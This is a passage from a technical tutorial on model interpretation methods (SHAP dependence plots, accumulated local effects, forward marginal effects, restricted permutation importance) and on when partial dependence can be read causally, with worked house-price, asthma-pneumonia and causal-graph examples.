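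Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and doesn't consider the marginal one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a common program for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a variant that treats all absent features as independent the clearest, though it creates even more unrealistic rows. An analyst who reports Shapley values should at least state which average the program used, as Sarpong and Commey recommend.

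### SHAP dependence plots

A *SHAP dependence plot* looks much like a test-set plot. It has one dot per case, with the case's real x1 on the horizontal axis, but the vertical axis shows the Shapley value of x1 for that case instead of the prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the plot as a richer alternative to partial dependence, because the dots can show vertical spread that the single line of a PD curve leaves out.

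With marginal averaging, the plot involves extrapolation even though every dot sits at an observed value. The program calculates each dot's height by combining the case's x1 with other cases' x2, and its x2 with other cases' x1.

Take two realistic houses with x1 = 2, one with x2 = 1.2 and one with x2 = 2.4. These are the heights of their dots:

| | House with x2 = 1.2 | House with x2 = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
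| Model f, marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Model g, marginal | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models predict 1.2 for the first house and 2.4 for the second, and these predictions don't change if x1 moves half a unit in either direction. The heights of 0.70 and −0.58 come entirely from g's predictions on artificial rows. The conditional heights don't depend on those rows, but they are nonzero for x1 even in a model that doesn't use it.

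*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) attributes the vertical spread in these plots to interactions with other features. In one example, about kidney disease, the effect of blood pressure seems to differ with the level of urea nitrogen in the blood. For g, the spread does come from an interaction, but that interaction affects the predictions for almost no real houses. Conditional averaging can produce spread without any interaction. Model D has no interactions, yet its conditional values for x1 vary with x2.

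The plot is easier to interpret if x1 does not interact with other features in the model. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) shows that in a boosted-tree model, the dots for such a feature lie on a vertically shifted copy of the PD curve. In some programs, developers can forbid a feature from interacting with others.

Developers can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so an auditor can't assume that PD or marginal Shapley values describe the predictions people receive.

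To check a suspicious dot, the analyst can draw the ICE curve for the same case and look only at plausible values of x1. For the house with x2 = 1.2, g's curve is flat from x1 = −0.8 to x1 = 3.2, a range that covers nearly every number of bedrooms found in houses of that size.

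## Small changes around observed cases

To compute partial dependence, the analyst gives every case every grid value, so even the smallest house gets a villa's bedroom count. Changing each case's x1 only slightly avoids most of these unrealistic rows. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley proposed in 2016 and later refined with Jingyu Zhu, adds up the resulting changes in prediction to form a curve.

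### Building an ALE curve

1. Cut the range of x1 into bins that hold equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, run the model twice, once with x1 at the left edge of the case's bin and once with x1 at the right edge. Leave the other entries alone.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these changes within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

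With bin edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K and n_k cases in bin k, the height at a value v in bin k(v) is

ALE(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) · Σ_{i in bin k} [ f(z_k, x2ᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, x2ᵢ) ] − c,

where c is the centring constant. The table applies this to six houses and model D, which predicts −0.5·x1 + x2. The edges are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| House | x1 | x2 | Bin | Prediction at left edge | Prediction at right edge | Change |
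|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.65 | −1.15 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.65 | −0.5 |

The average change is −0.5 in each bin, so the running sums at the four edges are 0, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. The formula gives each house the height at the right edge of its bin, and these heights average −1.0. Subtracting this average centres the curve, which then passes through 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. It falls by 0.5 per unit, which is model D's response to x1.

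Floor area cancels out because both predictions for a house use the same x2. At the edge x1 = −0.5, the average prediction is −0.85 for the two houses from bin 1 and 0.25 for the two from bin 2. This jump of 1.1 equals the difference in average floor area between the bins. A test-set plot includes such jumps, which make model D's plot rise, but ALE excludes them.

As the bins narrow, the curve's slope approaches E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = x1], the own effect in the earlier formula for the slope of a test-set plot.

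ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. With 2,000 cases, ALE takes 4,000 predictions however many bins the analyst chooses, while partial dependence with 20 grid values takes 40,000. The difference is larger for plots of two features at once. With 100 grid values per feature, Apley computed ALE on a laptop in less than a second and partial dependence in about eight minutes.

### Tests on a tree, a network and rented bicycles

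In a simulation, Apley placed 200 cases close to a diagonal line, gave them the outcome x1 + x2², and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x1, partial dependence was much too high because the tree overpredicted in a corner that contained no data. The ALE curve stayed close to the true straight line. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

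Apley also fitted a network to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One of its inputs was the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. In the partial dependence plot, rentals kept rising with this temperature even above 40°C. In the ALE plot, they peaked at about 26°C and then fell. He prefers the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense.

That argument is weaker than the one from the simulations. Both curves summarize the same network, and no one knows how feeling temperature truly affects its predictions. The network receives actual temperature as a separate input, which both methods hold fixed, but common sense about cycling on hot days concerns both temperatures rising together.

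### Three curves for one model

In the running example, the three methods give different answers for the model that predicts x1·x2. Earlier sections showed that partial dependence is zero everywhere and the test-set curve is 0.9·x1².

For ALE, the rate of change for a house is its x2, which averages 0.9·x1 among houses near a given x1. Adding up these average rates from zero gives 0.45·x1², half the height of the test-set curve, which also includes the cross effect. The table gives the heights before centring.

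| x1 | Partial dependence | ALE | Test-set curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

All three are correct. Setting x1 to 2 for every house would make the positive and negative predictions cancel, so they would average zero. Raising x1 slightly for houses that already have a high x1 would raise most of their predictions, because most of those houses are large. Houses with x1 = 2 have an average prediction of 3.6.

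Each house has a straight ICE curve with slope x2, so moving x1 from 0 to 2 raises the prediction by 2 for a house with x2 = 1 and doesn't change it for a house with x2 = 0. None of the three curves shows these individual responses. A single curve has to average them, and the average depends on which houses it includes, so no curve is "the" effect of x1 in this model. If the features were independent, all three curves would be flat and would still not show how individual houses respond.

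Apley uses this same model as an example and doesn't claim that ALE wins. He calls the choice between the two curves largely academic when the features interact this strongly, and advises looking at both features together. With a correlation of 0.9, his method splits the prediction into

x1·x2 = 0.9 + 0.45·(x1² − 1) + 0.45·(x2² − 1) + [x1·x2 − 0.45·(x1² + x2²)].

The first term is the average prediction, the next two are the centred ALE curves of x1 and x2, and the bracketed term is the interaction. For a house with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the first three terms add to 1.8 and the interaction is −1.8, which gives the correct prediction of zero. The curve for x1 alone does not show this interaction.

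### What ALE misses in the gap

The models f = x2 and g make the same predictions unless x1 and x2 differ by more than 2. The partial dependence of g rises by 1.9 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. With very narrow bins, its ALE curve rises by less than 0.0001 over the same range, because at any x1, almost no nearby houses have a floor area for which the models differ. The ALE curve of f is exactly flat.

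ALE keeps the unrealistic rows out of the average, so its curve can't show whether g does something odd on them. ICE curves can. A large difference between partial dependence and ALE is also a reason to look more closely, although an ordinary interaction can cause one too, as in the model x1·x2.

Quantile bins are wide at the ends of the range, which weakens the protection there. With 2,000 cases and 20 bins, the last bin runs from about 1.6 to about 3.4. A house with x1 = 1.7 and x2 = 1.0 is ordinary, but ALE moves it to x1 = 3.4, where g adds 2 to its prediction. On average, g's curve rises by roughly 0.3 in that bin. With 100 bins, the last bin starts at about 2.3 and the rise shrinks to roughly 0.02. An analyst who sees a sudden turn at either end of an ALE curve should check the bin's width before interpreting the turn.

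### Objections to ALE

The most common misreading is to read the whole curve as what would happen to one case. Apley himself warns against this. Each part of the curve comes from different cases, and no small house contributed to the part for high x1. In the x1·x2 model, combining different houses in this way produces a U-shaped curve, even though the prediction for each house follows a straight line.

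He replies that for an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature, the joined curve recovers the contribution of x1 exactly. He adds that even then the curve is trustworthy only for combinations of features that the data cover. For other models, the analyst can plot the average change in each bin as a short line and leave the lines unjoined. This looks less elegant, but readers are less likely to mistake it for one case's response.

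**The number of bins** is a compromise. Wide bins move cases too far, as the example of g shows, while narrow bins contain few cases. Suppose a tree's prediction jumps by 1 at x1 = 0.5 for half of the houses near that point and not for the rest, so the true average jump is 0.5. With 2,000 cases in 20 bins, 100 houses determine the estimate, and its standard error is 0.05. With 200 bins, only ten houses do, and the standard error is 0.16. Because ALE adds up the changes, an error at the jump also carries over to every point on the curve to its right. The number of bins matters less for a smooth model, since narrower bins also make each change smaller.

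When two features are very strongly correlated, even small steps can produce cases unlike any in the data. With a correlation of 0.9, x1 has a standard deviation of 0.44 among houses of the same size, and if x1 is split into 20 bins, a central bin is only 0.13 wide. With a correlation of 0.999, that standard deviation falls to 0.045, so the same bin is almost three standard deviations wide. To make the steps as small relative to the standard deviation as before, the analyst would need about 200 bins, with ten cases in each. If two features are always equal, any change to one alone produces a case unlike the data. It may then be best to change both features together and report a joint effect.

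A yes-or-no feature can only change from one value to the other, so it doesn't allow small steps. That change can create an impossible row as easily in ALE as in partial dependence.

### Steps of a chosen size, and curves for groups

Someone who wants to know what one more bedroom does to a prediction doesn't need a curve. They can raise x1 by a chosen step h for each case and record the change, which statisticians call a *forward marginal effect*:

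FMEᵢ = f(x1ᵢ + h, x2ᵢ) − f(x1ᵢ, x2ᵢ).

Each case starts from its own x1, so there are no bins to add up. In the x1·x2 model with h = 0.5, the effect is 0.7 for a house with x2 = 1.4 and −0.7 for a house with x2 = −1.4. The effects average zero over all houses, so the analyst should report their spread as well as their average.

The step has to suit the data, because a larger step creates more implausible combinations of feature values. In the running example, 2.3% of houses have an x1 more than two standard deviations above what is usual for their floor area. This share rises to about 4% after a step of 0.1 and about 20% after a step of 0.5. The analyst can leave out the implausible cases, as long as they report how many there were. A single step can also miss a curve in the model's response. If a model predicts (x1 − 0.25)², a step from 0 to 0.5 leaves the prediction unchanged, although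 it falls and then rises in between. Running the model at a few values between 0 and 0.5 would show this.

*Regional effect plots* help when the response to a feature differs between cases. A program looks for a split on another feature, such as x2 < 0 against x2 ≥ 0, that makes the curves within each group as similar as possible. It may split the groups again, like a decision tree. It then draws an average curve for each group. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues where the outcome rose for half the cases and fell for the others, one split would replace the flat average with one rising line and one falling line.

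For the x1·x2 model, splitting at x2 = 0 gives one group with an average slope of 0.8 and another with −0.8. The standard deviation of the slopes is 0.6 within each group, compared with 1 among all houses, so responses still differ considerably within each group. Each group's curve should also stop where the group has very few houses. Fewer than 0.2% of the houses with a positive x2 have an x1 below −1, so the curve for that group should not extend below −1.

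*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two regional methods, REPID and GADGET, both from research led by Herbinger. It also mentions RHALE, a version of ALE that shows how much the changes in prediction vary between cases and sets its bins to balance bias against noise.

### Shuffling within plausible limits

Like Hooker and Mentch, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that analysts who measure permutation importance should shuffle x1 only in ways that suit the rest of each row. Their main procedure works as follows:

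1. Replace each value of every feature by a normal score, which is the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the score of x1 from the scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the errors of these predictions among the cases, and add each shuffled error to the prediction for its new case.
4. Turn the resulting scores back into values of x1, run the model and measure the error.

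If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, as they do in the running example, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. A house with x2 = 1.3 gets a new x1 of 1.17 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.44, whereas free shuffling could have given it an x1 of −2.

The mean squared change in model g's prediction is 2.8 under free shuffling and practically zero under restricted shuffling. Like ALE, restricted shuffling cannot distinguish f from g.

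Borgonovo and colleagues also tested the procedure on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. With free shuffling, the most important feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots. Shuffling it raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so after shuffling the model would do far worse than always guessing the average price. With restricted shuffling, ZN's importance fell to 0.72.

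Shapley values for the same regression had similar problems. For an entry with a market value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property-tax feature had a Shapley value of 448, and the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, as expected, since trees can't predict beyond the range of observed prices.

These results make a good case against free shuffling for regressions with product terms, but they don't show which restriction to use. A second procedure by the same researchers generates the new values with *knockoffs*, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. It gave ZN an importance of 54, 75 times the first procedure's figure.

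Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that such restrictions understate the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch's simulation with ten features, where x1 has a coefficient of 1 and x7 has a coefficient of 0.5, illustrates this. In the benchmark values that Borgonovo and colleagues calculated for this simulation, raising the correlation between x1 and x2 from 0 to 0.9 lowers the importance of x1 from 0.167 to 0.033. This is below x7's importance of 0.044, although the outcome still responds twice as strongly to x1.

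Zhu and Apley consider this as worrying as extrapolation, especially if someone may later control the features separately and break their correlation. Their alternative adds up small changes along many paths through the data, without averaging them first. The feature's importance is the variance of the resulting curves. For model D, this importance is 0.25, the variance of −0.5·x1, whatever the correlation.

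The two sides want an importance score to measure different things. Borgonovo and colleagues describe restricted shuffling as measuring how much the model's accuracy depends on information that only x1 provides, and it does measure that. But the score falls when another feature resembles x1, which is misleading for someone studying how the model responds to x1.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built an importance index from ALE's steps. They conclude that extrapolation still affects it, because its values were far from their benchmark. Much of that gap comes from how the index is defined. The index averages the squared changes across bins, so it shrinks as the bins become narrower, even for a linear model that extrapolates perfectly. With a coefficient of 1, a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten equal bins, the index is 0.005, while the corresponding benchmark for an uncorrelated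 feature is 0.083.

### Training rows or held-out rows?

Partial dependence and ALE don't use outcomes, so the analyst can compute them on the training rows as well as on the test set. Practitioners disagree about which is better. The training set has more rows, but a model that has memorised them may behave unusually there.

Heiß and colleagues compared the options in simulations with three data settings and either 1,250 or 10,000 cases. They used two kinds of model, boosted trees and a generalised additive model, which sums smooth curves for single features and pairs. They trained each kind once with well-tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit. Then they estimated the curves in three ways:

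- They trained on all cases and used the same cases for the curve.
- They trained on 80% of the cases and used the other 20% for the curve.
- They used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the second procedure with a different fifth held out each time and averages the five curves.

They repeated the experiment 30 times with new data and measured the error as the mean squared distance from the same kind of curve for the true function. The table shows the errors for x1 with 1,250 cases and well-tuned models. The true function here is x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9.

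| Model and curve | Training rows | 20% held out | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, partial dependence | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| Boosted trees, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |
| Additive model, partial dependence | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| Additive model, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |

For the boosted trees, the choice of curve mattered far more than the choice of rows. Almost all of the error in their partial dependence was bias, meaning the curves differed from the true function in the same way each time. Extrapolation is the likely cause, because the additive model, which can represent the true function, had little error on the same data.

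The choice of rows mattered much more for ALE. Using the held-out fifth instead of the training rows nearly tripled the error for the boosted trees and raised it almost sevenfold for the additive model. This is because ALE estimates each part of the curve from only the cases in one bin, whereas partial dependence uses every case at every grid value. The held-out fifth has 250 cases, and Heiß and colleagues used about 100 bins, so a bin has 2.5 cases on average and about eight bins are likely to be empty. An empty bin provides no estimate of the change there, which can bias everything to its right.

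Their formulas describe the same difference. The variance from the choice of rows is proportional to 1/n for partial dependence and to K/n for ALE with K equally filled bins, if the variation of the changes within a bin stays the same. For the boosted trees on held-out rows, this variance was 0.0004 for partial dependence and 0.0140 for ALE. This variance disappears if x1 doesn't interact with other features in the model, because every case in a bin then has the same change. With 10,000 cases, 2,000 of them held out, the total ALE error of the boosted trees fell from 0.0471 to 0.0054.

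Heiß and colleagues found no systematic extra bias from using training rows, even for models that overfitted. For the overfitted boosted trees, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 on training rows and 0.53 on held-out rows. They conclude that training rows are usually safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good choice if the model may overfit.

That advice is for people who want to learn about the process that generated the data, since the errors are distances from the true function. Someone studying one particular model wants that model's curve, which cross-validation doesn't provide because it averages the curves of five other models. This analyst does best with as many rows as possible from the population of interest, including training rows that come from it. Comparing predictions with outcomes still requires held-out rows. With only 250 cases, using ten bins instead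 of 100 would put 25 cases in each.

The simulations are also quite limited. None of the settings has more than seven features, and only one of them has correlated features.

### Which method for which question

| Method | Question it answers | What the analyst needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set plot | How do predictions differ between cases with different x1? | Logged predictions and x1 | A slope that comes from correlated features looks like a response |
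| Matching, narrow groups, or regression on the predictions | How do predictions differ when only x1 differs noticeably? | A log of all inputs and predictions | Too few comparable cases, or an input missing from the log |
| ICE curve | How does the prediction for one case change as x1 changes? | The model and the case | The curve continues to values that are implausible for the case |
| Partial dependence | What would the average prediction be if every case had this x1? | The model and a sample of cases | Unrealistic rows affect the average, or opposite responses cancel |
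| ALE | How does the model respond, on average, to small changes near each x1? | The model and enough cases in every bin | Bins that are too wide or nearly empty, or a reader who takes the curve for one case's response |
| Forward marginal effect | How much does a step of a given size change each prediction? | The model, the cases and a sensible step | The step is too large for some cases or hides a bend |
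| Regional effect plot | Which groups of cases respond differently? | The model and many cases | Splits that reflect noise, or curves drawn where a group has no cases |
| Restricted permutation | How much accuracy depends on information that only x1 provides? | The model, outcomes and a way to generate plausible values of x1 | A feature with a strong response gets a low score because another feature resembles it |

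## From the model's response to what would happen in the world

ICE curves, partial dependence and ALE all describe the model. Someone who plans to change the feature itself, by raising a salary or treating a patient, needs to know how the real outcome would change. The model's response can differ from that change, even if the response is measured exactly and the model predicts very accurately.

### How an exact response can mislead

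**An unmeasured common cause.** Suppose an insurer predicts burglaries from whether a house has an alarm. Of 2,000 houses, half are in a high-crime district, where 80% have alarms, and half are in a quiet district, where 20% do. An alarm halves the risk of burglary in both districts.

| | Yearly risk with an alarm | Yearly risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| High-crime district | 5% | 10% |
| Quiet district | 1% | 2% |
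| Both districts together | 4.2% | 3.6% |

If the insurer has no record of the district, the best possible model predicts the risks in the bottom row. Changing the alarm entry from "no" to "yes" then raises the predicted risk by 0.6 percentage points, although installing an alarm would halve the real risk. A hidden cause can distort what a model learns even though, as an earlier section explained, it can't distort the measurement of the model's response.

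**Reverse causation** means that the outcome causes the feature. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. Suppose each hour of study adds 5 points on average, study time has a standard deviation of 2 hours, and other influences on the grade have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best linear model then adds 0.1 hours to its estimate for every extra point. If the teacher gives a student 10 bonus points, the estimate rises by an hour, but the student has not studied any longer.

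A model can also use features that neither cause the outcome nor result from it. A lenient marker doesn't make students study more, but knowing who marked the exam helps the teacher infer study time from the grade. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a linear model with five features explained 94% of the variation in the outcome. All five coefficients had an absolute value of about one third, although three of the features had no effect on the outcome.

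**A feature can affect the outcome through another input** that the analyst holds fixed. In the running example, the price depends only on floor area, x2, and model B's predicted price equals x2, so its response to the number of bedrooms, x1, is zero. If owners add bedrooms by building extensions, x1 influences x2, and raising x1 by 1 raises the price by 0.9 on average. If they divide existing rooms instead, the floor area and the price stay the same.

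As the first section noted, the data can't show whether x1 influences x2. The causal effect of x1 is 0.9, the slope of the test-set plot, if it does, and zero, the model's response, if it doesn't.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

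Another method was less accurate but produced rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. People with asthma probably also sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing.

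A hospital that followed such a model might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average. The researchers chose logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight. They knew ways to repair the networks too, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk.

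Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that adds together curves for single features and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest and the 0.843 of logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers could read this effect directly from the model, so there was no doubt about how it responded to asthma. They could also delete or redraw the asthma term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

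### Why test accuracy did not expose the problem

The 4,352 test patients came from the same dataset as the 9,847 training patients. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so they too had survived more often, and the model's low predictions for them were accurate.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated for the asthma patients in the test set. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 25%, the mean squared error for these patients rises from about 0.048 to 0.088. The model that would be dangerous to use therefore scores better, and a larger test set would only make this result more certain.

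Asthma comes before the unrecorded treatment and leads doctors to treat the pneumonia more intensively, so the treatment is not an ordinary confounder. The lower risk may correctly describe how patients with asthma fare under that care. But to decide whom to send home, the hospital needs to know the risk without hospital care, and the data contain few asthma patients who went without it.

Another repair Caruana and colleagues list is to remove the asthma feature, but this may not be enough. The dataset also records wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly reveal who has asthma.

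### When partial dependence matches a causal effect

Partial dependence averages the model's predictions after giving every case the same x1. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula has the same form as one that Judea Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. With X2 standing for all the other inputs, the two formulas are

PD(v) = E[ f(v, X2) ]

E[Y | do(X1 = v)] = E[ E[Y | X1 = v, X2] ].

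In both formulas, the outer average runs over the X2 of all cases, not just those with x1 = v. The left side of the second formula is the average outcome if someone sets x1 to v for everyone. The right sides are equal if the model is perfect, meaning that f(v, x2) is the true average outcome for cases with x1 = v and X2 = x2.

In the alarm example, a perfect model that also has the district as an input gives a partial dependence of (5% + 1%)/2 = 3% with an alarm and (10% + 2%)/2 = 6% without one. If the district is the only common cause, these are the risks that would result from giving every house an alarm or removing them all.

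Pearl's formula is valid only if the other inputs satisfy the *back-door criterion*. To check this, the analyst needs a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The descendants of x1 are all the variables that one can reach from x1 by following the arrows. A back-door path connects x1 to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into x1. The directions of its other arrows don't matter. The criterion has two parts:

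- None of the other inputs is a descendant of x1.
- The other inputs block every back-door path.

An input blocks a path if it is a link in a chain (a → m → b) or a common cause (a ← m → b) on that path. A common effect (a → m ← b) blocks the path only if neither it nor any of its descendants is among the inputs. For example, suppose rain and markets are unrelated, and a café is full exactly when it rains or there is a market. Among the days when the café is full, every dry day is a market day, so rain and markets are related once we know the café is full.

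Each of the misleading cases above violates the back-door criterion. If the district is left out, the path alarm ← district → burglary stays open. When the outcome causes the feature, the arrow from outcome to feature is itself a back-door path, and it contains no other variable that could block it. When extra bedrooms increase the floor area, floor area is a descendant of x1, and the criterion does not allow adjusting for descendants.

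Adding inputs doesn't always help. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, x4 influences both x1 and the outcome, so the model has to include it. But x3 and x5 both influence x4, and x3 also influences x1, while x5 also influences the outcome. Including x4 blocks the path from x1 to the outcome through x4 alone, but opens one that runs through x3, x4 and x5, so the model also has to include x3 or x5.

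Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model with good predictive performance, enough knowledge of the causal structure to ensure that the back-door criterion holds, and a suitable plot. Accuracy on the test set isn't enough to establish the first, because the model also has to be accurate on the recombined rows. Suppose floor area influences the number of bedrooms and not the reverse, so that the back-door criterion holds in the running example and the true effect of x1 is zero. Model g, which differs from model B only on combinations that almost never occur, predicts real prices practically as well as model B does. Yet its partial dependence rises by 1.9 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2.

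### House prices and air pollution

Zhao and Hastie tried this on the Boston Housing data, with the concentration of nitrogen oxides as the feature. They assumed that pollution doesn't influence any of the other inputs, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that these inputs block every back-door path. They based both assumptions on what they called "subjective judgment". The partial dependence plots of three models suggested that pollution hardly affects house values until it reaches a certain level, where values drop sharply. Zhao and Hastie did not claim that the drop was causal, because remaining confounding could also explain it.

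The back-door assumption is easier to defend when the feature comes last. In a dataset of 39,797 news articles, Zhao and Hastie studied how positive or negative the title was. Publishers usually choose the title late in the process, so it is unlikely to influence the other inputs. A plot of the outcomes suggested that the title's tone could change the number of shares by up to 30%, but partial dependence put the effect at no more than 10%. But timing doesn't rule out an unrecorded common cause, such as a dramatic event that leads to both a strong title and many shares.

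In a scatter plot, Boston house values rose with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves of a random forest fell, mostly at short distances. Zhao and Hastie read the scatter plot as showing the *total effect* of distance, which includes its effects through other variables, such as lower crime in the suburbs. They read the ICE curves as showing the *direct effect*, which remains when those variables stay fixed. On this reading, buyers would pay more to live near the employment centres if everything else were equal.

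Here the simpler plot gives the total effect, but only if nothing influences both distance and house values. Zhao and Hastie justify this by saying that location is unlikely to result from the other variables. That argument does not rule out an unrecorded common cause, such as the coastline.

### Letting the other inputs change

*Causal Dependence Plots* show how predictions change when other inputs respond to the altered feature. To draw one, as Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, explain, the analyst needs equations for how the inputs influence one another. The procedure for the total effect is:

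1. Choose a grid of values for x1.
2. For each case and grid value, set x1 to that value and recalculate every input that depends on it. Keep the case's own deviations from the equations.
3. Run the model on the new rows.
4. Draw one curve per case and their average.

Their main example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, all on artificial scales:

F = 2P³ + noise

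S = F − P² + noise.

P is uniform between 0 and 1.5. Suppose a model has learned the second equation exactly and predicts F − P². Take a graduate with P = 0.5 and F = 0.30. The first equation gives expected funding of 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, so the graduate's school has 0.05 more than expected. The model predicts 0.30 − 0.5² = 0.05.

Now set P to 1. For the total effect, funding becomes 2 + 0.05 = 2.05 and the prediction becomes 2.05 − 1 = 1.05, an increase of 1. For the direct effect, funding stays at 0.30 and the prediction becomes 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, a decrease of 0.75. These are the averages over all graduates:

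| Parental income P | Total dependence | Direct dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.56 |

Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct curves are always identical to the ICE curves, and that their average is identical to partial dependence. They stress that this result is about the model's predictions and not necessarily the real outcome. In the random forest they trained on data from these equations, the direct curve rises even though the true direct effect is negative. Extrapolation probably contributes to this, because real funding is close to zero at P = 0, but partial dependence also combines P = 0 with funding values from the richest areas.

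In this example, an ordinary test-set plot would match the total dependence curve, because nothing influences parental income. The plot and the curve differ when the feature has both causes and effects among the inputs. In the loan example from the first section, a $10,000 rise in salary has a direct effect of $10,000 on the score and a total effect of $25,000, while a test-set plot would show a difference of $35,000.

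Loftus and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of proteins in human cells. As the protein PKA increased, the predicted level of another protein rose in the total dependence plot but fell in the partial dependence, ALE and Shapley plots. Someone looking for a way to raise the second protein could draw opposite conclusions depending on which plot they used.

The analyst rarely knows the equations, and if they are wrong, the plot can mislead even when the model is correct, as the researchers' simulations show. They suggest drawing the curves for several plausible causal graphs. In data on breast tumours, an algorithm that infers causal graphs couldn't determine whether cell size influences cell shape or the reverse, and the total dependence on cell shape differed depending on which direction was assumed. The range of curves shows how much this uncertainty matters, but it is not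 a confidence interval, and the correct graph may not be among those tried.

Even with the right equations, the plot shows only the model's predictions. It can show how an actual pay rise would change an applicant's score, which is useful to the applicant. It shows how the pay rise would change the chance of repayment only if the model also captures the causes of repayment.

### Uses that do not require a causal effect

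A lender or a bicycle-rental company may need only a forecast. In *fmeffects*, a paper on software for forward marginal effects, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) studied a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points raised its predictions by 108 bicycles on average. They warn against reading this effect as causal but note that the company could still use the model to decide how many bicycles to provide. The company can forecast rentals for a dry day without knowing whether dry air itself attracts cyclists, as long as the relationships in the data stay the same.

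Temperature, which Löwe and colleagues name as a confounder, is already an input to their model and stays fixed when humidity changes. The greater concern is anything the inputs don't fully capture, such as hours of sunshine, which the model receives only as a rough weather category.

Response curves can also reveal implausible behaviour before anyone uses the model. Caruana and colleagues found an example in the pneumonia data without making any causal assumption. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when they checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database apparently stored both normal and unmeasured rates as zero.

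This kind of check depends on the reader recognising that something is wrong. The researchers questioned the asthma rule because it was counterintuitive. If confounding had made a known risk factor look twice as dangerous as it is, the curve would have gone in the expected direction, and they might not have questioned it.

A surprising curve can also suggest a hypothesis. Zhao and Hastie defend this use but insist the plots should not replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

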